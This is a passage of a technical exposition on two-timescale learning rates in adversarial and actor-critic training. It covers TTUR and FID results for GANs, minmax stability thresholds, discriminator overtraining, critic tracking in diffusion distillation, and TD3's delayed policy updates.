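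For the image experiments, Heusel and colleagues introduced a new measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which has since become standard. It passes real and generated images through a pretrained image classifier, records the activations of a late layer, and summarises each set by its mean m and covariance C. The distance is

‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2))

where the subscript w marks the real images. With a single activation, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better.

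The experiments tested DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and WGAN-GP adds a penalty that keeps the slope of that score near 1. CelebA contains celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and LSUN contains photographs of bedrooms. The table gives learning rates in units of 0.0001.

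| Model and data | TTUR: discriminator / generator rate | Rate ratio ρ | Baseline: shared rate | FID with TTUR | FID of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.1 / 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 1 / 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.1 / 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 / 1 | 3 | 1, with five discriminator steps | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 / 1 | 3 | 1, with five discriminator steps | 9.5 | 20.5 |

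Heusel and colleagues ran each image setting eight times and removed the fixed random seeds from the DCGAN code. TTUR gave a lower FID and a much narrower spread across runs. They also trained WGAN-GP to generate text character by character, with ten runs per setting, and measured how far the frequencies of short character sequences differed from those in real text. TTUR reduced this distance from 0.38 to 0.35 for four-character sequences and from 0.77 to 0.74 for six-character sequences.

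These are best-case figures for both methods. Heusel and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each method, using FID itself to judge whether training was stable, and they report the score at the best stopping point. On CelebA and LSUN, every DCGAN baseline run diverged, so the baseline scores come from 70,000 updates, while TTUR kept improving until 225,000 and 340,000 updates, respectively. The gap on those datasets is mainly due to the baseline diverging. On CIFAR-10, TTUR improves DCGAN's FID by less than one point.

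### Which network was slower

In all three DCGAN experiments, the discriminator had a lower learning rate than the generator, by a factor of 5 to 50. This does not fit the usual summary of TTUR, given in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), that the generator learns slowly so that the discriminator can keep up.

The CelebA comparison is especially clean because the diverging baseline and the successful TTUR run differed only in the discriminator's learning rate, which was 50 times lower in the TTUR run. People cite this experiment for the benefits of a fast discriminator, but the improvement came from slowing the discriminator down.

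Heusel and colleagues argue in an appendix that the learning rate is a poor measure of speed. The discriminator converges if the generator's updates disturb it only slightly, and the size of that disturbance also depends on the generator's loss function and its current value, the optimiser, the strength of the gradient that reaches the generator, the architecture and the regularisation. A generator with a high learning rate may therefore disturb the discriminator very little. They conclude that practitioners should search for the two rates independently, without assuming that either should be larger.

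The tracking formula from the previous section, (L·a)/(λ·b), supports the idea that a low rate ratio is harmless if L/λ is small enough. On CelebA, a/b is 50, so an error of 0.1 would require L/λ to be 0.002.

The appendix supports the argument with only one DCGAN run on CelebA with equal learning rates, in which the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose. This shows that equal rates do not produce equal progress, but it does not measure how much the generator's updates disturb the discriminator. A direct test would freeze the generator at intervals, train a copy of the discriminator to completion, and record how far the original was from it. Without such a measurement, any pair of rates that works can count as a successful separation of timescales, and the theory no longer predicts which network should have the higher rate. Another possible explanation for the CelebA result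 is that the slow discriminator helped because it stayed imperfect and kept giving the generator a usable gradient.

In the WGAN-GP comparison, the baseline that Heusel and colleagues label "one time-scale" has more timescale separation than TTUR, measured by the sum of step sizes as in the previous section. The baseline follows the original WGAN-GP code, which updates the discriminator five times for each generator update (ten times for text), so its discriminator advances 5 units for each unit of the generator. TTUR updates the discriminator once per generator update, at three times the generator's learning rate, so its discriminator advances 3 units.

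TTUR's advantage there may come largely from more frequent generator updates. Heusel and colleagues compared the two methods by wall-clock time, which is the fair comparison for a practitioner. If updating either network takes the same amount of computation, the baseline performs six network updates for each generator update and TTUR performs two, so TTUR's generator gets about three times as many updates per hour.

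TTUR performed about the same as equal learning rates on BEGAN (Boundary Equilibrium GAN), over eight runs each on CelebA and LSUN. BEGAN has a built-in controller that holds the average loss on generated images at a fixed fraction of the average loss on real ones. Heusel and colleagues explain that this controller also fixes the relation between the two networks' gradients, so changing the learning rates does not guarantee timescale separation. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that TTUR helps only when the GAN has no other mechanism that balances the two networks.

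### Separate rates or extra discriminator steps

Taking extra discriminator steps per generator step is an older method than the two-timescale update rule. The extra steps approximate the fully trained discriminator that the 2014 convergence argument requires, as Padala and Gujar (2018) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. The Wasserstein GAN also takes several discriminator steps per generator step.

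For tracking a moving target, k steps at learning rate b are nearly equivalent to one step at rate k·b. Five steps at 0.01 remove 4.9% of the discriminator's error, and one step at 0.05 removes 5%. The five small steps are less noisy, though, because they average over five fresh batches instead of using just one.

The noisy tracking example from the previous section puts numbers on this, with a generator that moves the target by 0.001 per update:

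| Discriminator schedule | Squared error from drift | Squared error from noise | Total | Discriminator updates per generator update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 1 |
| One step at 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 1 |
| Five steps at 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5 |

Here the higher rate makes tracking worse because it adds noise and removes only a small amount of drift. The extra steps cut the total error to about a third but take five times the discriminator computation. With a faster generator or larger batches, drift would dominate the error, and the higher rate would do almost as well as the extra steps with a fifth of the discriminator computation.

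The learning rate can also be raised only so far. In the saddle example, a rate of 0.01 was already too high for x, and no schedule for y could have fixed that. Extra steps avoid this limit, so they are safer when the discriminator's loss is steep. When the discriminator trains stably at a higher rate, separate rates take less computation, and the WGAN-GP results suggest that this advantage can outweigh weaker separation.

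### GAN recipes since 2025

R3GAN relies on the loss function for stability. Its discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, whereas a standard discriminator scores each image separately. Two penalties also limit the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, R1 at real images and R2 at generated ones.

The penalties are meant to make the discriminator flat once the generator matches the data, so that nothing pushes the generator away again. In the one-point example above, R1 on the score wx equals (γ/2)w², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the weight decay that Heusel and colleagues proposed for A4.

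Huang and colleagues prove that the regularised GAN converges from any starting point close enough to the solution if the learning rates are small. The proof treats the two networks as one joint system and needs no separation of timescales. It does not cover the start of training, when the networks are far from the solution, and the experiments show that training can fail at that stage. On a dataset of stacked digits with 1,000 equally common combinations, training with R1 alone met the theory's conditions but diverged quickly, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 combinations. A conventional GAN loss with the same two penalties was also stable but produced only 693.

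R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 × 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the model Huang and colleagues started from. They list a regularised loss, a small learning rate without momentum, and no normalisation layers as the choices whose violation often makes training fail, and do not include a faster discriminator.

The recipe has spread beyond image generation. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, includes a GAN baseline that follows it, with the penalty strength falling linearly from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. Unlike most discriminators, the baseline's discriminator bootstraps, because some of its "real" samples come from the current version of the model being trained. Its labels can therefore be wrong in the same way as a critic's targets.

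### Tracking networks in diffusion distillation

The tracking problem now has a prominent place outside GANs. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and distillation trains a student to do the same in one to four. In distribution matching distillation (DMD), the student's update depends on two estimates of a score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. A frozen diffusion model, the teacher, gives the score for the teacher's images. A second network, the critic, gives the score for the student's images. Training proceeds in four steps:

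1. The student generates an image, and the algorithm adds noise to it.
2. The teacher and the critic each estimate the score at the noisy image.
3. The student moves its image along the teacher's score minus the critic's.
4. The critic trains to remove the noise from the student's images, which keeps its score up to date.

The critic is an evaluator, and its best response is the exact score of the student's current distribution. Suppose that images differ only in brightness, and that the teacher's images are normally distributed around 0 and the student's around m, both with variance 1. A lagging critic estimates the student's mean as m′ instead of m. At brightness x, the teacher's score is −x and the critic's is −(x − m′), so the difference, which drives the student's update, is −m′. The update doesn't depend on m, so a student that has already reached 0 keeps getting darker as long as m′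 is positive.

If the critic's estimate m′ moves towards the student's brightness m at rate b, and the student moves at rate a, then m behaves like a damped spring and oscillates when b is less than 4a. Starting from m = m′ = 1 with equal rates, m overshoots 0 and reaches about −0.3 before it comes back. With b = 5a, m approaches 0 without crossing it.

In *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) observed this symptom in full-scale training. When they removed the original DMD's second loss, a regression objective, the average brightness of the student's images fluctuated and did not settle. They attributed the instability to a critic that failed to track the student. They cited TTUR for the remedy, but separated the timescales by updating the critic five times per student update instead of using different learning rates. This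 gave good stability, matched the original method's quality on ImageNet and converged much faster. The resulting method, DMD2, became a common starting point for later work. *Phased DMD* (2025) also updates the critic more often than the student so that the critic can follow the student's changing output.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most informative ablations in *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*. For large text-to-image models, they use five critic updates per student update at equal learning rates. On ImageNet, they use one critic update per student update and give the student eight times the critic's learning rate. Measured by the sum of step sizes, the critic is five times as fast as the student in the first recipe and one eighth as fast in the second, a fortyfold difference.

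The ImageNet choice, which raised the student's learning rate from one to eight times the critic's, lowered FID from 51.2 to 37.1 for the smallest models, from 30.8 to 19.1 for the middle size and from 12.3 to 8.9 for the largest. The spring model would predict severe overshooting at that ratio. It fails here for the reasons in the appendix on TTUR: the optimiser rescales gradients, the algorithm normalises the student's update, and the nominal rate is a poor guide to how fast the student's images change. The comparison also stopped at 200,000 updates, so part of the gain may come from the student having moved further by then.

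A faster schedule did not make up for a critic that was too small. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained the smallest student, with 33 million weights, using a critic of the same size and increasingly large teachers. FID improved to 28.5 with a medium teacher, then worsened to 40.2 with a teacher of 675 million weights. With a teacher of 951 million weights, training collapsed and FID reached 247. Every collapse they observed involved a critic smaller than its teacher. When the critic grew along with the teacher, FID improved with each increase in size, from 34.0 to 21.4.

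Five critic updates per student update sped up early training, but FID still settled at a much worse value with the small critic than with a large one. Training the small critic on the student's images before distillation began did not prevent collapse either. Extra updates reduce a critic's tracking error, but not the approximation error of a network that is too small. Wu, Wang and colleagues consider it an open theoretical question why a stronger teacher destabilises a small critic.

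The critic's inputs limit it in a similar way. A four-step student produces blurry images at the first step and sharp ones at the last, but the usual critic learns a single score for the mixture, so even a perfectly trained one gives the wrong direction for each step. Giving the critic the step number as an input lowered FID from 8.08 to 6.90 in the ImageNet setting with large networks.

Large critics take a lot of compute, and many video systems pair a teacher of 14 billion weights with a critic of 1.3 billion. When Wu, Wang and colleagues enlarged the critic in that configuration to 14 billion weights, the total score on a video benchmark rose only from 83.94 to 84.26. On ImageNet, they found that a copy of the large teacher with small trainable adapters outperformed a student-sized critic, with under 1% as many trainable weights.

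## How much faster the evaluator must learn

Heusel and colleagues proved convergence when the generator's learning rate becomes vanishingly small relative to the discriminator's, but trained their GANs at fixed learning-rate ratios between 0.02 and 3. The guarantees possible with a fixed ratio depend on which points count as solutions.

### Nash points and minmax points

Let x be the learner's weights, y the evaluator's weights, and f(x, y) a quantity that the learner lowers and the evaluator raises, such as V in a GAN. At a local Nash point, neither network can do better by making a small change to its own weights while the other's stay fixed. At a local minmax point, the same is true of the evaluator, but for the learner, no small change to x lowers f once the evaluator has made its best nearby response to that change.

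Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, made the minmax notion precise. They let the evaluator respond only within a distance that shrinks to zero as the learner's move does, so the property depends only on f very close to the point. They argue that this is the right target for GANs because the generator comes first and the best discriminator is chosen for that generator.

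Second derivatives give a quick test when each network has one weight. Both slopes must be zero at either kind of point. Write f_xx and f_yy for the curvature of f in x and in y, and f_xy for how much the slope in one variable changes with the other. Then a point is

- a strict Nash point if f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0
- a strict minmax point if f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0

The last expression is the curvature of f in x when y follows its best response. Since f_yy is negative, the response never makes this curvature smaller than f_xx, so every strict Nash point is also a minmax point, but the converse is false. For real networks, the same tests apply to matrices of second derivatives.

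Some games have no Nash point, such as Jin and colleagues' example f = sin(x + y). Here y can raise f unless the sine is already 1, and at points where it is 1, x can lower f by moving in either direction. Those points are still minmax points, though not strict ones, because y can bring the sine back to 1 after any move of x.

### From an infinite ratio to a finite one

Suppose x follows gradient descent on f while y follows gradient ascent ρ times as fast. A point is stable if the pair returns to it after any small enough disturbance. Jin and colleagues proved that as ρ goes to infinity, the stable points become exactly the strict minmax points, apart from possible degenerate points where f_yy is zero. They also proved that for any fixed ρ, some game has a strict minmax point that is unstable, and another has a stable point that is not a solution whether x or y moves first.

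Training cannot use an infinite ratio. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, instead fixed the game and studied which finite ratios work. They considered points where both slopes are zero and neither f_yy nor the minmax curvature is zero. Their Theorem 3 shows that such a point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold ρ* if and only if it is a strict minmax point. Theorem 4 shows that if a point is stable at equal rates but is not a strict minmax point, it is unstable at every ratio above some finite value. These results are compatible with the negative result of Jin and colleagues because the threshold differs from game to game.

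With one weight each, the updates near a point at the origin follow the matrix

[ −f_xx  −f_xy ]
[ ρf_xy  ρf_yy ]

The point is stable exactly when the trace, −f_xx + ρf_yy, is negative and the determinant, ρ(f_xy² − f_xx·f_yy), is positive.

### A solution that needs a fast evaluator

The function f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4 is a simplified relative of one of Fiez and Ratliff's examples. It has f_xx = −1, f_yy = −1/2 and f_xy = 2. The minmax curvature at the origin is −1 + 4/(1/2) = 7, so the origin is a strict minmax point, but it is not a Nash point because f_xx is negative.

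With y frozen at 0, f is −x²/2, so x can lower it without limit by moving away from the origin. At x = 2 the learner's loss has fallen from 0 to −2, but the evaluator's best response, y = 8, would raise it to 14. This is a simple example of exploitation, because the learner's loss falls only while the evaluator does not respond.

The trace is 1 − ρ/2 and the determinant is 3.5ρ. Since the determinant is always positive, the origin is stable exactly when the trace is negative, which means ρ > 2. At equal rates the pair spirals outwards, and at ρ = 2 it circles the origin.

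The same game shows that "local Nash equilibrium" is the wrong name for the point in Heusel and colleagues' theorem. The evaluator's best response, y = 4x, is unique, stable and smooth, and with y at that value, x shrinks towards 0 at a rate of 7x. Borkar's argument therefore applies, and it gives convergence to the origin, which is not a Nash point. In a game of this kind, a two-timescale method converges to a minmax point. Fiez and Ratliff add that the claim of convergence to a Nash point holds only if training starts close to one, an assumption that avoids the question of which points are stable.

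The threshold also depends on the units of the weights. Replacing x with 10x describes the same family of learners, but the game becomes f = −50x² + 20xy − y²/4 and the trace becomes 100 − ρ/2, so the threshold rises from 2 to 200. The slope is ten times as steep in the new weight, which also has a tenth as far to move, so the learner is effectively 100 times faster at the same nominal rate. This supports Heusel and colleagues' view that the learning rate is a poor measure of speed.

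### A false solution that a slow evaluator allows

For f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, the second derivatives are f_xx = 2, f_yy = 1 and f_xy = 2. The evaluator updates y to raise f, but when x = 0, f has its minimum in y at the origin, so the origin is neither a Nash point nor a minmax point. Yet the trace is ρ − 2 and the determinant is 2ρ, so the pair converges to the origin whenever ρ is below 2, including at equal rates.

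A fast learner moves to its own best response, x = −y. If y drifts up to 0.1, x moves to about −0.1, and the evaluator's slope, 2x + y, becomes −0.1, which pushes y back down. The learner's reactions therefore hold the evaluator at its worst point. Above ρ = 2, x reacts too slowly to stop y from moving away.

The origin would be a valid solution if the evaluator moved first and the learner responded. In the actor-critic results of Bhatnagar and colleagues, both orders of play led to the same optimal values. Here they do not, so the rate ratio determines which problem the training solves. In the game with the minmax point at the origin, training can settle at the solution only because the evaluator reacts fast enough to make the learner worse off if it moves away.

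Fiez and Ratliff's false solution combines both effects in a game with two weights per network. For training to settle there, one pair of weights requires a ratio below 2 and the other a ratio above 0.5, so training at equal rates settles at a point that is not a solution in either order. They also built a version that adds two true Nash points. From the same starting position, training converged to the false point at a ratio of 0.75, circled near it at 2, and reached a Nash point at 5 and at 12.

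### What the thresholds do not cover

All these stability results are local, meaning they describe what happens after a small disturbance near a point. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small. Training can also end in a cycle instead of at a point. Local results also don't identify the best overall solution, because gradient methods need not stop there. In an example from Jin and colleagues, f = 0.2xy − cos y, the best overall solution is x = 0 with y = π or y = −π, but the slope in x is not zero at either point, so x moves away.

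The ratio of learning rates can affect which solution training reaches. In a game with three solutions from Fiez and Ratliff, a run that started at (−10, −2) with equal rates ended at a Nash point near (10.6, −9). With a faster evaluator, the run ended at a minmax point much closer to the start, near (−11, −11).

ρ* is hard to compute in practice. A point can switch between stable and unstable only when two eigenvalues of the update matrix add up to zero. Fiez and Ratliff construct a polynomial in ρ that is zero whenever this happens, and take its largest positive root as ρ*. If each network has one weight, the two eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the root is where the trace is zero. In general, the calculation needs the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two networks' weight counts. For two networks with a million weights each, that is a trillion rows.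 The calculation also requires knowing the solution in advance. Their threshold for false solutions in Theorem 4 is looser, since a false point may become unstable well below it.

Raising the ratio too far above the threshold slows convergence even in the simple minmax game. The pair approaches the origin fastest at a ratio of about 60, where the error shrinks at a rate of roughly 14 per unit of learner time. As the ratio grows further, the rate falls towards 7, the minmax curvature. By Fiez and Ratliff's formula, the largest learning rate at which the learner still converges also falls, from about 0.11 at a ratio of 10 to 0.004 at a ratio of 1,000.

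With noisy gradients, Fiez and Ratliff prove local convergence when both learning rates shrink and their ratio stays fixed above ρ*, so a(n)/b(n) does not have to go to zero, even though Borkar's theorem requires it to. Their results assume that the two losses are exact opposites. An actor and a critic do not meet this assumption, because the critic minimizes its own prediction error. Fiez and Ratliff expect their method for computing thresholds to extend to games without opposite losses, but they do not work out the actor-critic case.

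### Ratio and penalty in GANs

The one-point GAN of the previous section, with all real data at 0 and all generated samples at θ, is known as the Dirac-GAN. Without a penalty, the second derivative in the discriminator's weight w is zero at the solution, so the theorems do not apply. Fiez and Ratliff calculate that the updates then circle the solution at every ratio. More timescale separation only makes the circling faster. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) studies such degenerate points more generally. It shows that two-timescale gradient training avoids some non-strict minmax points. It also analyses extragradient, an alternative that computes each update from the gradient at the point a trial step would reach.

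In this example, a gradient penalty of strength μ equals (μ/2)w² and makes the solution a strict minmax point that is stable at every positive ratio. Fiez and Ratliff prove the same for larger GANs with either the R1 or the R2 penalty. They assume that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator is flat around the data once it does, and that some regularity conditions hold. In theory, such GANs therefore have no threshold, and the ratio changes only how fast training converges. Fiez and Ratliff also show that the discriminator needs at least half as many weights as the generator, whatever the ratio.

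In the Dirac-GAN, the convergence rate is the smaller of the real parts of (ρμ ± √(ρ²μ² − ρ))/2. The table gives this rate per unit of learner time.

| Rate ratio ρ | Speed with μ = 0.3 | Speed with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.25 |

By the formula, the best ratio is 1/μ², so the discriminator should learn faster when the penalty is weaker. The best ratio is about 11 at μ = 0.3 and 1 at μ = 1. Fiez and Ratliff's simulations are consistent with this. At μ = 0.3, a ratio of 8 did better than 16, although the path at 8 still circled a little. At μ = 1, every ratio above 1 slowed convergence.

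They then trained image GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA at 32 × 32 pixels, with the R1 penalty and the log D(G(z)) loss. They fixed the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and varied only the discriminator's. They scored images generated with a running average of the generator's weights. The table shows the mean FID (lower is better) over three runs with the heaviest averaging, a factor of 0.9999.

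| Rate ratio ρ | CIFAR-10, μ = 10, 150,000 updates | CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 150,000 updates | CIFAR-10, μ = 1, 300,000 updates | CelebA, μ = 10, 150,000 updates | CelebA, μ = 1, 150,000 updates | CelebA, μ = 1, 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.29 | 24.60 | 22.40 | 7.07 | 7.01 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 21.05 | 18.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 21.62 | 19.49 | 17.72 | 5.93 | 5.59 | 4.95 |
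| 8 | 22.52 | 20.27 | 18.45 | 6.43 | 5.70 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain comes from raising the ratio from 1 to 2. On CIFAR-10 after 300,000 updates, this lowers FID by 3.9 points, and the scores at 2, 4 and 8 lie within 0.8 points of each other. A ratio of 4 is best in every column, and 8 is slightly worse.

On CIFAR-10, weight averaging helped the equal-rate runs most. Moving from the lightest averaging Fiez and Ratliff tried (0.99) to the heaviest lowered FID by 3.7 points at a ratio of 1 and by 2.6 at a ratio of 8. They read this as a sign that timescale separation had already damped some of the circling that averaging smooths out. On CelebA, the gains from averaging were small and did not follow this pattern.

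Fiez and Ratliff see the same trade-off between ratio and penalty in the images as in the Dirac-GAN, but the evidence from the images is weaker than that implies. Under the 1/μ² rule, a tenfold change in penalty should change the best ratio by a factor of 100, but the best ratio stayed at 4. The trade-off shows most clearly on CelebA, where raising the ratio from 4 to 8 worsened the score by 0.50 points with the strong penalty and 0.11 with the weak one. These GANs also used RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, so the nominal ratio is not the one in the formula.

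The design is cleaner than Heusel and colleagues' comparison, which tuned both rates, but raising the ratio also raised the discriminator's learning rate, from 0.0001 to as much as 0.0008. The gain could therefore have come from the ratio or from speeding up a discriminator that had been learning too slowly in absolute terms. A run with a shared learning rate of 0.0004 for both networks would have distinguished these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

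### When the discriminator gets too good

A fully trained evaluator, which the stability theorems treat as the ideal, can be nearly useless to the generator under the original GAN loss. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, inside a space with a dimension for every pixel value. Real images probably also lie on a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable part, just as two lines drawn at random in a room almost never touch.

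"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" proves that when real and generated images lie on low-dimensional surfaces that don't perfectly align, a perfect discriminator exists. It outputs 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and it is flat around almost every point of both surfaces, so it gives the generator no gradient to follow. If a discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient under the loss log(1 − D) is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M reflects how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. This bound shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect one.

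To measure the effect, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were already good. In the worst case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps.

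The alternative loss, which maximises log D(G(z)), has the opposite problem. In the same experiment, its gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates that used them noticeably lowered image quality. Arjovsky and Bottou also prove that these updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors behave like independent random noise at every point, though they say this assumption is too strong. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, concludes that the alternative loss reduces the vanishing gradient problem but does not fully solve it, and that it contributes to unstable training.

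The Dirac-GAN shows both failures. If the generator is fixed at θ = 1 and there is no penalty, w keeps falling as the discriminator trains. With the original loss, the generator's gradient is 0.27 at w = −1, 0.03 at w = −5 and 0.0005 at w = −10. With the alternative loss, it is 0.73, 5.0 and 10. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes this dilemma, in which a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback and an excellent one gives it almost none.

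Fiez and Ratliff argue that when the ratio of the learner's step size to the evaluator's goes to zero, as in Borkar's scheme, the evaluator can reach equilibrium so quickly that progress stalls. They list vanishing gradients and mode collapse among the results, and think a moderate fixed ratio avoids this problem.

### Losses that tolerate a well-trained discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed training the discriminator to measure the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which a fully trained discriminator measures under the original loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, whenever the two surfaces don't overlap, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the Dirac-GAN, it is the distance from θ to 0, so it shrinks steadily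 as the generator improves.

A Wasserstein GAN limits the slope of the discriminator's score to estimate the Wasserstein distance. In the Dirac-GAN with the slope capped at 1, the best discriminator for any positive θ has w = −1, and the generator receives a gradient of size 1 whether θ is 10 or 0.01. Training the discriminator to completion therefore doesn't shrink the gradient, so five discriminator steps per generator step are a reasonable choice. The problem now occurs at the solution, θ = 0, where the best w jumps from −1 to 1 as θ goes from positive to negative. No finite ratio of discriminator to generator speed keeps w at its best value there, and a generator with a fixed step size keeps overshooting.

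The R1 penalty avoids this jump, as weight decay did in the previous section, and it also limits how confident the discriminator can become. With μ = 0.3 and θ = 1, the fully trained discriminator has w of about −0.94, and the generator's gradient is 0.26 under the original loss and 0.67 under the alternative one. At θ = 10 the gradients are 0.006 and 0.43, so the penalty works far from the solution only when combined with the alternative loss. Fiez and Ratliff used this combination, which may be why a ratio of 8 hurt their results so little.

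Researchers still choose the ratio by trial and error in recent recipes, such as the 2026 diffusion distillation schedules of Wu, Wang and colleagues. The theory gives no formula to replace this search, because the threshold depends on curvatures at a solution not yet found and on how the optimiser rescales each weight. Fiez and Ratliff's results suggest a search that takes little compute, in which the penalty and the generator's learning rate stay fixed while the discriminator's rate is set to two, four and eight times the generator's.

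## Delayed policy updates in actor-critic training

The best-known update schedule in actor-critic training comes from Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 algorithm, which updates the actor once for every two critic updates. They introduced this delay to break the feedback loop between a critic that overestimates values and the actor trained on its estimates. Fiez and Ratliff's thresholds do not cover actor-critic training.

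### The overestimation loop

The loop starts when the critic overestimates the value of its actor's policy. Fujimoto and colleagues measured this in DDPG on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes under the current actor. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

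Their explanation compares two updates to the same actor, both of the same small length. The real update follows the gradient of the learned critic. The hypothetical one follows the gradient of the true values, which nobody knows during training. The argument has four steps:

1. The critic's gradient is the direction in which the critic's rating rises fastest. For a small enough step, the critic therefore rates the really updated actor at least as highly as the hypothetical one.
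2. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical actor's true value is at least as high as the really updated actor's.
3. Assume that the critic does not, on average, underrate the hypothetical actor.
4. Chaining these together, the critic's rating of the really updated actor is at least as high as that actor's true value.

Suppose an action has two components, and the critic correctly estimates the current action's value as 10. The true slope is (3, 0), so only the first component matters, but the critic's slope is (3, 4). A step of length 0.1 along the true slope raises the true value to 10.3. A step of the same length along the critic's slope mostly changes the second component, so it raises the true value to only 10.18 while raising the critic's estimate to 10.5. The critic now overestimates the value by 0.32. The overestimate would be the same if the error in the slope were −4 instead of 4.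 Errors that average to zero therefore do not cancel, because the actor always moves towards the side where the critic overestimates.

The third step is the weak point of the argument. A critic that is already too pessimistic can go through the same steps without ending up overestimating, and TD3's separate remedy of training the critics towards the lower of two critics' estimates tends to make them more pessimistic. The argument also fixes the length of both actor updates. Without that restriction, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the critic is right on average for all the actors between the current one and the hypothetical one.

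An excess of 0.32 would matter little if it affected only one estimate, but bootstrapping passes it to others. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic learns the true return plus the discounted sum of the residuals from that step on, where a residual is the amount by which an estimate exceeds its target. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that exceeds its target by only 0.1 at every step ends up 10 too high.

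The actor then shifts toward the actions with inflated values and gets worse, and the critic has to estimate its value from targets that are already wrong. This loop requires both the critic's errors and the actor's updates. In the target-network experiment described in the next section, the values diverged only when the actor kept learning.

### One pass through TD3

TD3 trains one actor and two critics, and keeps a slowly updated target copy of each. With d = 2, every step in the environment proceeds as follows:

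1. The actor chooses an action, the algorithm adds some random noise for exploration, and the resulting transition goes into a store of past experience.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of 100 stored transitions.
3. For each transition, the target actor proposes an action in the next state, again with a little noise. Both target critics rate it, and the lower rating, discounted and added to the reward, becomes the training target.
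4. Both critics take one gradient step towards that target.
5. On every second step only, the actor takes one gradient step, and all three target copies then move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

Actor updates use only the first critic's gradient. The second critic affects the actor indirectly, through the critics' training targets. In one million steps, each critic gets about a million updates and the actor about half a million.

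The target networks also update only once every d steps, so d affects how old the critics' targets are. A target network that moves 0.5% of the way toward a fixed network at every step halves its distance to that network in about 138 steps. With d = 2, this takes about 277 steps.

### The 2018 ablation

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the delay on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (which has four legs). The table gives the return averaged over the last ten evaluations of each of ten one-million-step trials. The runs in the two right-hand columns start from the team's retuned DDPG, without TD3's other additions.

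| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the delay | Retuned DDPG | Retuned DDPG with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9533 | 9591 | 8401 | 7589 |
| Hopper | 3305 | 2407 | 1062 | 1465 |
| Walker2d | 4565 | 4696 | 2362 | 2460 |
| Ant | 4185 | 3754 | 564 | 896 |

Removing the delay from the full TD3 algorithm lowered the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Only the Hopper result is large compared with the noise. On Ant, TD3's best scores had a standard deviation of 1,000 across the ten trials, so the difference of 431 between the two averages is about what chance would produce. Removing the rule of using the lower of two critics' estimates reduced returns far more, to 850 on Ant.

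The delay achieved these scores with half as many actor updates, so it saves computation even where the scores tie. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of slowing the actor, because Fujimoto and colleagues' delay also applies to the target networks. The gain on Hopper could come from the slower actor, the slower targets or both.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* uses d = 2, meaning that the actor is updated once for every two critic updates. A larger d was expected to reduce the accumulated error further, but it would have left the actor with too few updates, because the critic was updated only once per environment step to keep the comparison with other algorithms fair.

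### Update counts and learning rates

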